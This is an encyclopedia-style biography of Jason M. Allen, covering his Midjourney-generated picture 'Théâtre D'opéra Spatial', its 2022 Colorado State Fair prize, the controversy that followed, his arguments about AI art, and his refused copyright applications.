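# Jason M. Allen: the Colorado game designer behind a prize-winning AI picture

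## Incarnate Games, Midjourney and the making of the picture

Jason M. Allen is an American game designer from Colorado, best known for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (French for "Space Opera Theater"), a picture he made in 2022 with Midjourney, a commercial AI service that turns written descriptions into images. It shows figures in classical dress standing in a Baroque hall and looking through an enormous round window at a bright landscape. The picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair that August and drew furious complaints from artists. Allen responded in many interviews, became one of the best-known defenders of AI-made art, and later went to court to be recognised as the picture's author under US law.

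Allen was 39 and lived in Pueblo West when Roose (2022) wrote about him in the New York Times article *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*. He ran Incarnate Games, a studio that made tabletop games, and he commissioned human artists to illustrate them. The studio's product was a box of cards, dice and plastic figures. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* wrongly called him a video game designer, while Gizmodo's *The Winner of a Colorado Art Competition Used AI* correctly described Incarnate Games as a tabletop company.

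### A small publisher of board games

Incarnate Games dates from 2013. A 2017 company announcement, BroadwayWorld's *Colorado Board Game Designers Launch Ascended Kings on Kickstarter*, described its business as building "detailed universes that make room for multiple games", with one story running through all of them. Westword's *Digital Artwork That Won State Fair Award Is Causing Nationwide Controversy* reports that by 2022 Allen, its founder and president, was presenting it as a company that explored "emerging markets, new technologies, and their impact on the gaming industry". The one game it can be shown to have published fits the older description much better.

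In that game, *Ascended Kings*, two to four players each command a king in an arena while walls of fire push the fighters together. A king who dies returns as another creature, a Revenant, so nobody has to leave the game early. Whoever gathers all four bloodstones can try to seize the Omega Stone and win, according to a listing by the shop Board Game Bliss. The company's announcements named Allen as designer and Dylan Pierpont as concept artist and illustrator, while the shop credits both men with the design.

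Allen took years to get the game to its buyers. According to Board Game Authority's *Ascended Kings Board Game & Graphic Novel Now on Kickstarter* (2016), he showed it at the Gen Con games convention in 2016 and announced a crowdfunding campaign for that October, with the game at $85 and a 60-page graphic novel set in the same world at $25. The campaign he eventually fulfilled closed in August 2017, and he hoped to hand out finished copies at Gen Con within weeks. In Incarnate Games' *Ascended Kings Board Game & Graphic Novel* (2018), he told backers that he had opened the first boxes to find pieces scattered everywhere, some figures misshapen, and walls of fire that players could see through. Allen (2019) explained in *Ascended Kings Board Game & Graphic Novel* that the Chinese manufacturer had fallen out with the firm that represented him, two years after the campaign closed, and that for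 a while he expected to restart production from the beginning.

The finished games reached Allen's Colorado warehouse in December 2019. In early 2020 he told backers that he was planning a first visit to a trade show, where he hoped to find distributors, and that the company was in the business for the long term. Copies went out to American and Canadian backers that September. The analog.games database entry for *Ascended Kings* gives 2018 as the year of publication, which matches neither the faulty convention copies nor the corrected ones. There is too little information about the company after 2022 to tell whether it is still in business or has published a second game.

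The same updates describe Allen's dealings with artists he hired. Between September 2015 and August 2016 he made three agreements with a pair of comics illustrators for the graphic novel, covering ten, forty-two and eight pages. By his account, which is one side of a dispute, he paid in full and all three deadlines passed without the complete work. In 2018 he hired another artist, Walter Ostlie, to correct what he had received. The corrections were very particular. A white rose on a princess's cape had to be gold, as the script required, and a king was missing his ring. Irises changed colour from page to page, which mattered to Allen because eye colour carried meaning in his invented world. One scene had copper light where the page before it had dark blue. Allen described himself as "a very detail oriented person".

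### How he came to Midjourney

Allen began experimenting with image generators in 2022. According to Roose, he was curious how the new programs would compare with the artists whose work he commissioned. Roose does not connect this curiosity to the late pages and wrong eye colours in the graphic novel, which had been finished long before.

That summer he received an invitation to a server on Discord, a chat platform, where people were trying out Midjourney. Roose writes that Allen became obsessed and made hundreds of images, amazed by how realistic they looked and by the program's apparent ability to produce whatever he typed. Allen said the results felt "demonically inspired", as if some otherworldly force were involved. He was mostly delighted, though the phrase, which spread widely, makes him sound frightened when quoted alone. He had used similar language with his backers in August 2020,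 when he joked that spirits might be sabotaging his shipments. His next thought about Midjourney was to show its pictures to the public.

### How an image generator of 2022 worked

Midjourney used diffusion, in which software starts from random noise and turns it step by step into an image that fits a written description. To train such software, engineers take a vast collection of captioned pictures and add more and more noise to them until only static remains. They then train a neural network to reverse the process by estimating, from a noisy picture and its caption, which part of the picture is noise. After enough examples, the network has learned a great deal about which shapes, colours and textures go with which words.

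To make a new picture, the software applies that skill to pure static, with no image underneath. The user types a prompt describing the picture they want. The network estimates the noise as if the static hid a picture matching the prompt, and the software removes a little of that noise. It then repeats both steps on the result. Broad areas of light and dark usually form first, and fine detail appears later.

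Allen gave Westword a looser but recognisable explanation, describing an algorithm that learns a task from examples and then extends what it has learned to billions of images from the internet. "It's like the image was already there," he said, "and now it's just revealing itself." That is a good description of how it feels to watch a picture sharpen on the screen, but it is slightly misleading about the mechanism, because the starting noise holds no picture. The image comes from the noise, the prompt and the patterns in the trained network, so the same prompt with fresh noise gives a different picture.

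The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) put Midjourney's instructions to users before the court. The instructions show the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" beside twelve different pictures. All twelve show a green ceramic jug shaped like an owl, but the form of the jug, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes vary. The company advised users to keep prompts short and simple, and told them that the program would randomise anything they left out. It also warned that the program did not understand grammar as people do, so a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The advice is Midjourney's own, though the Office was Allen's opponent in the case and chose material that suited its argument.

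A user sent a prompt as a chat message on Discord and within seconds received a two-by-two grid of four candidate images. If none appealed, the user could try again with the same words or new ones. A "variations" command returned four more pictures close in style and composition to one that looked promising. Another command enlarged a chosen picture by upscaling, in which the software adds resolution and estimates the detail missing from the small image.

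Allen could not ask Midjourney to correct a picture the way he had asked Ostlie, who drew a king's missing ring when Allen pointed it out. The Copyright Office observed in a footnote that generators able to revise a picture on plain-English instructions arrived only in early 2025. By its account, in 2022 Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole. The Office also found no sign that his earlier prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the later ones. If that is right, only Allen learned from one attempt to the next, as he found out which words produced which effects. The variations command was a partial exception, since it carried a chosen picture into the next round.

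### From 624 prompts to a canvas

The most detailed account of how *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* was made is in Allen's correspondence with the Copyright Office, which began asking questions after he applied to register the picture in September 2022. He would not disclose the prompts, so the account depends on his word.

Allen told the Office that he entered text prompts "at least 624 times". The prompts covered the overall subject of the piece and what he called the "big picture", the type of scene, and the genre. Other terms, some from the professional vocabulary of art, set the tone, style and era. He also specified how lifelike the image should be, how it should use colour, and how to compose and "finish" it. He used some of Midjourney's optional settings, which controlled things like the proportions of the frame and the quality of the rendering, but did not tell the Office which ones.

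Each prompt returned a grid of four images. Allen picked one, ran variations on it, and kept choosing until he had an image he considered "acceptable". His lawyer told the Copyright Office this meant that the image attracted him, resembled what he had set out to make, and made him want to develop it further. That image, before Allen changed anything by hand, is the Midjourney output.

Allen enlarged the output with Midjourney's upscaler, then used Photoshop to "beautify and adjust various cosmetic details/flaws/artifacts". Artifacts are small errors that generators leave behind. He enlarged the picture again with Gigapixel AI, a separate upscaling program, and a local shop printed it on canvas. The Copyright Office compared the picture before and after his edits and found that the Midjourney output was still present in substantial form.

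Two years later, in the complaint that opened his lawsuit, Allen described the work as more deliberate. The Fashion Law reported that he said he had "selected the colors, the style, and the era" and "arranged the elements in the image", using repeated prompts to direct Midjourney towards exact specifications. Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024) gave the number of prompts in its headline. The list he had given the Office is consistent with choosing colours and a style, but arranging the elements is a stronger claim. He had told the Office that his prompts dealt with composition, but as the Office pointed out, he never claimed to have specified how many people the picture should contain or where its light should fall.

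Reports of Allen's effort differ. Smithsonian magazine reported about 80 hours of work and more than 900 renderings, from which he chose three. In a Discord post quoted by Gizmodo, Allen described hundreds of images and "many weeks of fine tuning". He had a company to run, so he could plausibly have spread 80 hours over many weeks. If those hours covered everything, including editing, they average less than eight minutes per prompt.

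The image counts are harder to reconcile. If each of the 624 entries produced a grid of four images, there would be almost 2,500 candidates for this picture alone, far more than the 900 that Smithsonian magazine reported for all three. The figures could be consistent if the 900 included enlargements and counted each grid as one image, but neither Allen nor the magazine said so. The 624 figure at least has a clear source, since Allen gave it to a government office in support of an application.

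Allen told Westword that *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* belonged to a series, Space Opera Theatre, which he planned to unveil soon, and Westword printed another picture from it. In his 2024 complaint, he said that he displays and sells works made with the help of AI. He processed his three favourite pictures from the summer of 2022 with Photoshop and Gigapixel AI, had them printed on canvas, and entered all three in the digital art division of the state fair in Pueblo.

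## The State Fair prize and the charge of cheating

The Colorado State Fair has held art contests since 1887. In 2022 it had separate divisions for professional and emerging artists, and Allen, who had never entered an art contest, chose the emerging division. Under the fair's rulebook, *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2022), an artist belonged there if most of six descriptions applied. Two concerned students and people taking art classes. The other four appear to fit Allen well: no regular gallery shows, few awards, little income from selling art, and fewer than six juried exhibitions a year.

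Allen paid $11 for each of his three canvases. The fair accepted hand-delivered work on 30 July and opened the exhibition on 26 August. Allen told Roose that he was walking the fairground when he saw a blue ribbon hanging beside *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. First prize in his category was $300.

The award is usually dated 29 August, the date on the fair's list of winners. The judges probably decided earlier, because they met behind closed doors and the fair had planned to announce the accepted works on 5 August. Reports differ on the number of entries. Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* counted 21 in the digital category, out of 596 in the exhibition. The fair's list of accepted works has 18 pictures by 11 people in Allen's division. That agrees with *AI won an art contest*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, which gives him ten rivals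 with 15 works. Hyperallergic's figure may include rejected pictures or professional entries.

Allen announced the win on Midjourney's Discord server under the name Sincarnate. Boing Boing's *Jason Allen takes 1st place in digital category at Colorado State Fair* (2022) reproduced the post, in which he described the pictures as a personal project and promised to publish his "special prompt" later. He wrote that he had set out "to make a statement using Midjourney in a competitive manner".

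On 30 August a Twitter user, Genel Jumalon, posted a screenshot of the announcement with an obscene expression of disgust. Almost 90,000 people liked the tweet. Matthew Gault reported the story for Vice on 31 August, and the New York Times reached Allen by phone the same day. One Twitter user wrote that "the death of artistry" was under way. Another compared the win to letting robots into the Olympics. A third called AI pictures the digital version of the banana taped to a wall, a well-known piece of conceptual art. Olga Robak, spokeswoman for the Colorado Department of Agriculture, which oversees the fair, defended Allen by citing the same banana as something people had accepted as art. Some artists also defended him and compared Midjourney to Photoshop.

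Many of the angry posts called the win cheating. The Decoder's *AI artwork wins art competition and artists are upset* suggested that these critics assumed art must involve manual skill. Allen could have gone against that general view of art without cheating anyone. Whether he cheated depends on what the fair allowed, what he told the organizers, and whether the judges would have decided differently if they had known more.

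### What the rules allowed

Allen's category was called "Digital Arts/Digitally-Manipulated Photography". Digitally manipulated photography meant photographs that an artist had edited by more than 10%. His picture had not started as a photograph, so it had to qualify as digital art, which the Colorado State Fair defined as artistic work that used digital technology "as part of the creative or presentation process".

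That is a very broad definition. Midjourney, Photoshop and Gigapixel AI are all digital technology, and Allen used them to create the picture and prepare it for printing. The fair set no minimum for the artist's own share, though a critic could argue that technology was supposed to be only "part" of the process and that Midjourney had done nearly all of it. Allen had at least written the prompts, chosen among the results and edited the one he liked best. According to AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair*, he said he had refined "at least 10%" of the image in Photoshop. That figure matches the fair's threshold for edited photographs, but it did not affect whether his picture counted as digital art.

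A better objection is that the picture broke another rule, "Original artwork only". The fair did not define "original" in 2022. A year later, the Colorado State Fair's *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2023) defined it as a one-off piece "created directly by an artist's hand or a tool controlled by their hand(s)". Midjourney left a great deal to chance, so someone could reasonably say that Allen's hands did not control it. But the definition came too late to apply to him, and the same rulebook admitted AI-generated pictures to the digital category, so the fair evidently did not think its definition excluded them.

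Allen was right when he told Roose, "I won, and I didn't break any rules." Scott Stoller, the fair's general manager, found nothing in the requirements that prohibited the entry. In KOAA's local television report *AI-created artwork wins first place at Colorado State Fair, artist receives criticism*, he offered to review any violation anyone pointed out. Robak also saw no breach, and by 2 September nobody had filed a formal grievance. The following summer, Stoller said that no one had yet shown him a violation.

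### What he told the fair

The 2022 rules did not require artists to say whether they had used AI, but Allen submitted the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". Robak told Roose that this was adequate disclosure.

He also says he mentioned the program in person. He told KOAA that when he submitted the work, "the judges" asked how he had made it, he answered that he had used his computer and Midjourney, and they said it would go into the digital competition. He did not explain the whole process. The people he spoke to may have been staff, since Smithsonian magazine reports that he told fair officials about the program when he dropped off the picture. The two judges who awarded the prize, Dagny McKinley and Cal Duran, said afterwards that they had not known Midjourney was an AI program.

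It is unclear whether the judges ever saw the name Midjourney. According to The Decoder, the organisers did not carry over the words "via Midjourney", which seems to mean that the gallery display omitted them. Allen wrote on Discord that he should have asked for a correction, but that judging was already final when he saw the gallery. He added that the judges "had access to all the paperwork", but even if they did, they may not have read it.

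Even if they did, a judge who had never heard of Midjourney, one of several image generators that had come out that year, could have taken the name for an editing program or a print shop. Allen had spent weeks with the software and found its abilities hard to believe, so he had good reason to expect that other people would not guess what it did. One sentence saying that a program had generated the image from his written descriptions would have told the judges what they needed to know.

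Allen's win also affected the other entrants in the division for students and amateurs, most of whom had presumably drawn, photographed or edited their own pictures. Ashley Martin won $150 for second place and Jessica Hair won $75 for third. If the fair had excluded Allen and moved everyone up a place, Martin would have received $300 and Hair $150, and another artist would have placed third. Hair told a reporter that she had not had time to work out how she felt about losing to an AI-generated piece. She wondered whether the person who created the program should share the credit. On Discord, one of Allen's critics wrote that informed judges would have barred him and that he owed the runners-up "a massive apology".

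Allen responded by asking whether artists normally explain their process. "Are they judging the art or the method by which it was created?" he asked. He also asked whether judges should treat a piece an artist made while hanging upside down differently from the same piece made the usual way.

The comparison does not help him much, because an artist hanging upside down still makes the picture, and the complaint against Allen was that software had made his. Method also mattered in the fair's other categories. The fair sorted entries by medium and would not accept a heavily edited photograph as photography, however good it looked. Allen's naming of Midjourney on the entry is a stronger point in his favour. Someone trying to fool the judges would have left it off, and no rule would have stopped him. The evidence fits a man who told the truth but made little effort to ensure that anyone understood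 it. He may have thought that winning without explaining the technology would make his statement more forcefully, although he has not said so.

### Whether the judges would have chosen differently

Both judges said they would have given Allen first prize even if they had known about the AI. McKinley, a writer, told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture was one of the first things that attracted her. She mentioned the stage and the actors facing away towards another world, and called it a work "you want to sit with" while exploring the details. She compared AI to Photoshop or filters. Duran told the Pueblo Chieftain that the picture was still causing an uproar, which he found "kind of remarkable".

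McKinley and Duran gave these answers after the prize had become national news. By then, any other answer would have meant disowning a decision that was final under the fair's rules, and people are not very reliable at saying what they would have done with information they lacked. Still, the judges' reasons for the award concerned what they could see on the canvas and did not depend on believing that Allen had painted it. Only the two of them could know what they would have done, and nobody has produced evidence against their account.

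By the next year's contest, artists had to declare their use of AI. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reported 55 digital entries, 19 of them made with AI. The winners in both divisions worked without it, including Ashley Martin, who took the professional prize with *Disco Dan*. The only AI picture reported among the top three in either division was Lise Swanson's *Sedimental*, which came third among the professionals.

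AI pictures made up a third of the entries, so they would have taken about two of the six places if AI made no difference to the judging. They took one, but the difference could easily be chance, and the comparison doesn't account for how good the pictures were. The result shows that an AI picture could place when the judges knew how the artist had made it, but not that Allen's would have won in 2022 if the judges had known.

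### The sales and the fair's later rules

Allen had priced each of his 2022 prints at $750 after looking at what other artists charged. KOAA reported that he sold two of the three, including the winner at its full price. The fair kept a 25% commission on art sales. If the winning print sold through the fair, Allen received $562.50 for it, considerably more than the prize.

The fair considered excluding AI work the following year, a possibility Stoller had raised in his first interviews. He and Allen had also both talked about a separate category. The fair instead kept AI pictures in the digital category and added a sentence to its eligibility rules saying that artists "must disclose if art or artwork was created using an Artificial Intelligence Generator". In KOAA's *Controversial AI-created artwork that won first place, sparks changes*, Stoller said the judges would have this information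 and use their own discretion. Visitors would also be able to see what medium an artist had used.

Allen told the Denver Post that the new requirement amounted to a "discriminatory mark" against AI work, and told KOAA that he saw no need to distinguish between pictures made with a paintbrush, Photoshop or AI. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion to the organisers a year earlier, by his own account, that they create a category for AI art. A separate category would have marked such pictures at least as plainly as a line on a form. It would also have spared him from competing with people who resented his method, which may be why he preferred it.

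He entered again anyway. Before the July deadline, he said he would submit five AI-generated pieces and described his new work as "the best thing I've ever made". None of his entries reached the top three, but one, *Grand Finale*, won an award sponsored by the Pueblo Arts Alliance. The Colorado State Fair's *2023 Fine Arts Sponsored and Special Award Winners* (2023) lists it in the professional division, so Allen was no longer competing as an emerging artist.

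The disclosure rule appears in the Colorado State Fair's *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2024) and, with trivial changes of wording, in its *2026 Fine Arts Exhibition Competition and Entry Requirements* (2026), so it very probably applied in 2025 too. In 2026 the fair still put AI-generated pictures in the digital category instead of giving them their own. It also still defined original art as the work of an artist's hand or a hand-controlled tool, without explaining how an image generator fits that definition.

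Stoller spoke in 2023 of declarations for digital art, but the written rule covers every category, from painting to jewellery. The Colorado State Fair's *2026 Fine Arts Competition Entry Form* (2026) has artists answer yes or no for each work to show whether they created it with an AI generator. It does not define how much use of AI counts, so someone who generated a small part of a picture would have to decide which answer to circle. The answer for an entry like Allen's would plainly be yes, so a judge would not need to know what Midjourney was to learn that AI was used.

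## His arguments about art, jobs and responsibility

Many of Allen's critics cared less about the fair's rules than about what his win meant. Some denied that typing descriptions into a program could make anyone an artist, and others feared losing their livelihoods. Allen answered them in interviews that began at the end of August 2022, while he was driving to Las Vegas, and continued at about two a day, according to Westword. He often spoke off the cuff, and some of his statements are hard to reconcile.

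### Art as "transformation"

Allen told Westword that the essence of art is "transformation", in which a person brings a vision into a form that others can see and the audience reacts. "You've taken something from within and externalized it," he said. By this argument, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* is art because he imagined a scene, used Midjourney to put it on a screen, and got a reaction. Anger counts as a reaction as much as praise does, so on this definition the uproar supported his case.

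In the same answer he gave a looser version, "anything that someone does that evokes a reaction from its audience". That is broad enough to include heckling, so the argument depends on the vision and on how much of the picture came from Allen.

Allen started with an idea. In Colorado Public Radio's *Jason Allen's AI art won the Colorado fair* (2023), he described lying half asleep and having "a literal vision of women in Victorian dresses wearing space helmets", which he realised he could put into Midjourney. The finished picture has women in long robes, but no helmets are apparent. Allen told KOAA that his prompts used words like "elegant, opulent, lavish", which set a mood but don't specify shapes. He called this creative writing, and said that with Midjourney "you can watch your imagination appear on the screen".

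That is hard to reconcile with his remark to Westword that the image seemed to be "already there" and was revealing itself, which would mean that he found it rather than brought it out of himself. Westword compared the process to the old joke about carving an elephant by chipping away everything that doesn't look like one. Unlike a sculptor, who decides where to chip, Allen chose among images that the software had already composed.

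The two descriptions can both be partly true. Allen supplied the theme and the mood, and the software supplied the particular hall, window and poses. His lawyer told the US Copyright Office that Allen recognised one result as close to what he wanted. Painters also discover what they want while they work, so a change of plan does not disqualify him. But his definition doesn't specify how much of a work has to come from within, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

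In PC Gamer's *AI artist who won competition says art world is 'in denial'*, Allen called himself "a creative writer and an art director". Art directors do creative work, but people normally credit the illustrator with the illustration, as Incarnate Games itself did when it named Dylan Pierpont as the illustrator of *Ascended Kings*.

Allen argues that Midjourney is not a second person who could claim the credit. In KRDO's 2024 local television report *Should you be able to copyright art made using artificial intelligence?*, he said that crediting the computer was as ridiculous as telling an excavator operator that the backhoe had dug the basement. "It wouldn't exist without me," he said of the picture. This is a good reason not to call the software an artist, but it doesn't show that Allen made everything in the image. An excavator operator controls where each scoop goes, and a patron who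 ordered a portrait could also say that it wouldn't exist without them.

Another problem with the part of Allen's definition about the audience is that viewers may be reacting partly to work they wrongly believe someone did, and the definition treats that reaction like any other. The philosopher G. M. Trujillo Jr. began a blog post about the picture by praising it as a critic might praise a painting. Trujillo suggested that the women might be "kept women" shut away from nature and politics, or that the picture might be about class, and wrote that its expressive brush strokes "prove care for each element". Trujillo mentioned only afterwards that AI had generated the picture, so nobody had made those strokes.

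### The chess comparison

Allen asked Westword why people celebrated AI for beating humans at chess but not for winning at art. He was comparing his win to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the two victories are alike, it is inconsistent to admire Deep Blue's and resent Allen's.

Kasparov's match was not much like Allen's competition. Kasparov and everyone watching knew he was playing a computer, and the match was held to test him against it. The other artists in Allen's division had good reason to think they were competing with people, and the judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program. The critic quoted by CORDIS made a closer comparison by saying that we don't let robots compete in the Olympics. Someone can admire a fast machine and still not want it in a race against people. Allen had named Midjourney on his entry,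 so he was not like a chess player secretly using a computer, but his rivals had not agreed to compete against one.

The victories also differ in scale. Deep Blue beat the best human player at a game with a definite result. Two judges ranked Allen's picture first among 18 works by students and amateurs. That was enough to support his claim to PC Gamer that the technology "should be taken seriously", but it is little evidence of how Midjourney compared with the best human artists.

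The comparison also conflicts with Allen's account of his own role. Deep Blue was a contestant, so if AI won at the fair in the same sense, the ribbon was Midjourney's. Yet at about the same time, Allen was telling KOAA and Hyperallergic that AI was a tool like a paintbrush. He came closer to a consistent view when he told PC Gamer that AI had not done this "on its own yet". That makes the winner a person working with a machine, whereas people in 1997 were celebrating a machine's win.

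Allen partly answered his own question when he told Westword that very few people could ever compete with chess masters, but there are a great many artists, so "there's no analogy". He was right that more people had something to lose. The threat to artists was also of a different kind. People follow chess largely to see humans play, and a stronger machine doesn't spoil that, whereas a publisher who needs a book cover may only want the picture.

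### Who is to blame for lost work

Allen told Roose that he empathised with artists who feared for their jobs, but that they should direct their anger at companies that replace them, not at individuals who use image generators. "The ethics isn't in the technology," he said. "It's in the people." He told Westword that if a company passes over an artist to save money, "that's on them".

Allen's reasoning is that software doesn't decide whom to hire, and a hobbyist who makes a picture for pleasure doesn't take a commission from anyone. That is a fair point about hobbyists, but Allen also ran a company that hired illustrators. If he had replaced them with Midjourney, he would have been to blame under his own rule.

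RJ Palmer, a digital artist, had raised a different objection that August, before the prize made news. Palmer tweeted that the new generators were "explicitly trained on current working artists" and that "this thing wants our jobs". Roose explained that developers had gathered millions of images from the open web, so artists who posted their work might unwittingly have helped to train their competitors. If using the images this way was wrong, it was already wrong before any company turned an artist away. Allen's principle doesn't answer this objection, because people collected the pictures and other people, including Allen, paid to use the resulting generators.

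Allen told Hyperallergic that he had created an encyclopedia to train Midjourney on the work of more than 700 artists, living and dead, in search of "the best combination" for the visual language he wanted. Ordinary users could not retrain Midjourney, so he probably meant a reference list of artists whose names he could try in prompts. Either way, he knew other people's styles were useful to him and chose among them deliberately.

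Allen replied in an interview that September that the training objection was shallow, because human artists also learn by looking at other people's art and adopting its techniques. The comparison has some force, since painters don't ask permission to learn from what they see in a museum. The commenter quoted by Hyperallergic who said everything in the picture was "very literally stolen" was wrong if they meant that the software had pasted together pieces of existing works. But a student who learns from an illustrator becomes one more illustrator, usually after years of practice, while Midjourney's developers sold anyone with a subscription the ability to produce pictures in seconds. Palmer's side thinks that difference is large enough to require consent, and Allen assumes it isn't when he compares the software's training to human learning.

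Artists and writers have both sued AI developers. A group of visual artists was already doing so when Allen spoke to Colorado Public Radio in 2023. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reported that the AI company Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors, about $3,100 per title, which some of them considered small compensation for a continuing threat. That settlement concerns books and does not decide what image companies owe illustrators, but it makes a developer pay, and Allen had left developers out of his advice about whom to blame.

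By 2024 Allen was himself complaining that others were "blatantly and repeatedly stealing" his picture, according to BluPrint. Hyperallergic's *Who Owns the Copyright for an AI-Generated Artwork?* reported his allegation that people were selling reproductions on Etsy, an online marketplace. He also said he could not charge the usual licensing fees because people now saw his work as less valuable. Mind Matters' *AI-using artist who claimed "art is dead" seeks copyright anyway* repeated the journalist Lucas Ropek's criticism in Gizmodo that Allen's complaint was ironic, since Midjourney's critics accuse it of stealing too.

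The charge is partly fair. Allen can consistently hold that selling copies of a finished picture is theft while learning from it is not, and artists commonly draw that line. But he was describing strangers who profited from his work without permission and reduced what he could earn from it, which is much the same as what had worried Palmer.

### "This isn't going to stop"

Allen made his best-known statement at the end of his conversation with Roose. "This isn't going to stop," he said. "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." Within days he told Westword that AI would bring "a wealth of opportunities" once people got past the shock. He told Hyperallergic that artists needed to go through the stages of grief, and asked whether they meant to hate AI for the rest of their lives.

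In each statement, Allen treats the technology as here to stay. The statements are also consistent about art if "art" in the first one means a trade that depends on a scarce manual skill. That trade could collapse while many more people became able to make pictures, and Allen told Westword that anyone can be an artist, "which is the way that it should be". But this is a generous reading of "Humans lost". If art means giving form to an inner vision, as he told Westword, a program that helps more people do that hasn't killed it. He spoke to Roose on the day the story broke, and he was probably exaggerating. But the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds later quoted the remark when describing an outcry that the prize signified the "end of art", so Allen had added to the alarm he was asking artists to get over.

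Allen was right in his narrower prediction that image generators would keep improving, but wrong to treat this as a reason to stop objecting. Even if nobody can stop a technology, people can still decide whether developers must pay for training pictures, or whether contest entrants must declare AI tools, as the state fair did in 2023. Inevitability also fits poorly with his view of responsibility, because blaming a company for dropping its illustrators makes sense only if it could have kept them. He may have thought that each company has a choice even though nobody can stop the general trend, which would be reasonable, but he did not say so explicitly.

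Allen appears to have taken no public position on AI regulation or the wider risks of AI, apart from his complaint that the fair's disclosure rule was a "discriminatory mark".

### From "not an artist" to oil prints

In 2022 Allen defended the picture as art but described himself as "not an artist", according to IFLScience. He had received hate mail, but told Westword that people he met in person were "very loving and interested" and that he was glad to have helped start a debate. A year later he was calling himself "the guy that opened Pandora's Box" and telling Colorado Public Radio that "art doesn't create itself". By June 2024, when Schwartz (2024) introduced him as a podcast guest in *You Can Create Award-Winning Art With AI. Can You Copyright It?*, he had founded Art Incarnate. KRDO described him that autumn as a former game developer.

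By 2024 his tone had hardened. In Colorado Public Radio's *Colorado Springs artist appeals copyright rejection over AI art*, he said he had "lost a lot of respect for artists", especially those who had attacked him and still were. He presented himself as defending his right to express himself with AI against people pushing a hostile narrative "for some unknown agenda". In 2022 he had attributed artists' anger to grief and said he understood the ethics. Two years of abuse may explain the change, but illustrators worried about income have an obvious motive for objecting, which Allen had once acknowledged.

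His description of the software changed as well. He had described Midjourney's pictures as "demonically inspired", but now he said of AI, "It is a program. It is a machine." This helped his case in court that he was the picture's author, since the less the machine seems to do on its own, the more can be credited to him. He had already compared AI to a paintbrush in the first days of the controversy, so it would be unfair to say he invented the argument for the lawsuit. But he no longer spoke of AI as the winner. In January 2026 he was still asking the court to recognise his claim to the whole picture.

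In 2025, 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* reported that Allen was about to start selling oil-print reproductions of the picture. He said he had wondered about creating it "as if it were physically created by hand", and added, "Not actually, of course."

The plan fits his definition of art well enough, since an oil print is another way to give the vision a physical form. He may also have had a commercial reason, because a textured object is harder to copy than an image file, and he had been complaining about copies for a year. But the selling point is the appearance of handwork, which Allen had said a picture did not need in order to be art. His "of course" shows he was not trying to pass the prints off as paintings. He seems to have concluded that some buyers would like the picture better if it looked hand-painted.

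## His claim to be the picture's author in law

Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the US Copyright Office on 21 September 2022, three weeks after his prize became news. Under US law, a copyright begins as soon as an author puts a work into lasting form, even without registration. But courts presume that a registered copyright is valid. Authors also generally have to register before they can sue for copying, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which campaigns in court for the protection of AI-generated works.

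### The human authorship requirement and the disclaimer

Under the human authorship requirement, copyright protects only material that a human created. The Copyright Act uses the phrase "original works of authorship" and does not explicitly require an author to be human, but several of its rules would make little sense if authors could be nonhuman. For example, a copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can exercise some of the rights after the author dies. One federal appeals court refused copyright to a wildflower garden because natural forces had shaped it. Another held that a monkey could not sue under the Act.

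Many works combine material that a copyright applicant can claim with material that they can't. A publisher who adds new illustrations to an old novel can claim the illustrations, but anyone may still reprint the novel. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of unclaimable material, the US Copyright Office requires a disclaimer, a statement excluding whatever the applicant did not author. The disclaimer can be as short as "some preexisting material".

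The Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, and it applies the same rule to them. For Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for example, it registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which Kashtanova had made with Midjourney using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts.

### Three refusals

Allen's copyright application named him as the only author and did not mention AI, though he had named Midjourney on his state fair entry. He may have thought of the program as a tool like Photoshop that needed no mention, and the Copyright Office did not publish its guidance on AI-assisted works until March 2023. But the Office had learned from coverage of the prize that he had used Midjourney. An examiner asked him for his exact prompts, and later for the unedited picture.

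Allen supplied the unedited picture but described his prompts only in general terms. The Copyright Office quotes his explanation that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick: "once it becomes known, it seems far less impressive". The comparison is odd for someone trying to prove how much he contributed, since magic tricks are often easier than they look. If his prompts had specified the figures, their poses and the light, they would have been his best evidence. He may have wanted to keep them from competitors, although he had earlier promised to publish his "special prompt".

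The examiner accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship" through his edits and offered to consider registering the picture if he limited his claim to them. He declined, and the Office refused the application on 13 December 2022. In its refusal letter, quoted in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024), the Office was harsher than the examiner had earlier been about his edits. It wrote to his lawyer that Allen "did not paint, sketch, color, or otherwise fix any of the deposit" (the image he had submitted).

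On 24 January 2023 Allen asked the Copyright Office to reconsider. He argued that copyright depends on where the idea in a work came from, and that the controversy over the fair had improperly influenced the examiner. The Office refused again on 6 June. It was willing to register his Photoshop changes and, by Allen's account, the prompts, but found that he had no control over how Midjourney interpreted them. He tried again in July, and on 5 September 2023 the Copyright Review Board, which hears final appeals within the Office, also refused. It told him he could apply again with a disclaimer and explain why his edits deserved protection.

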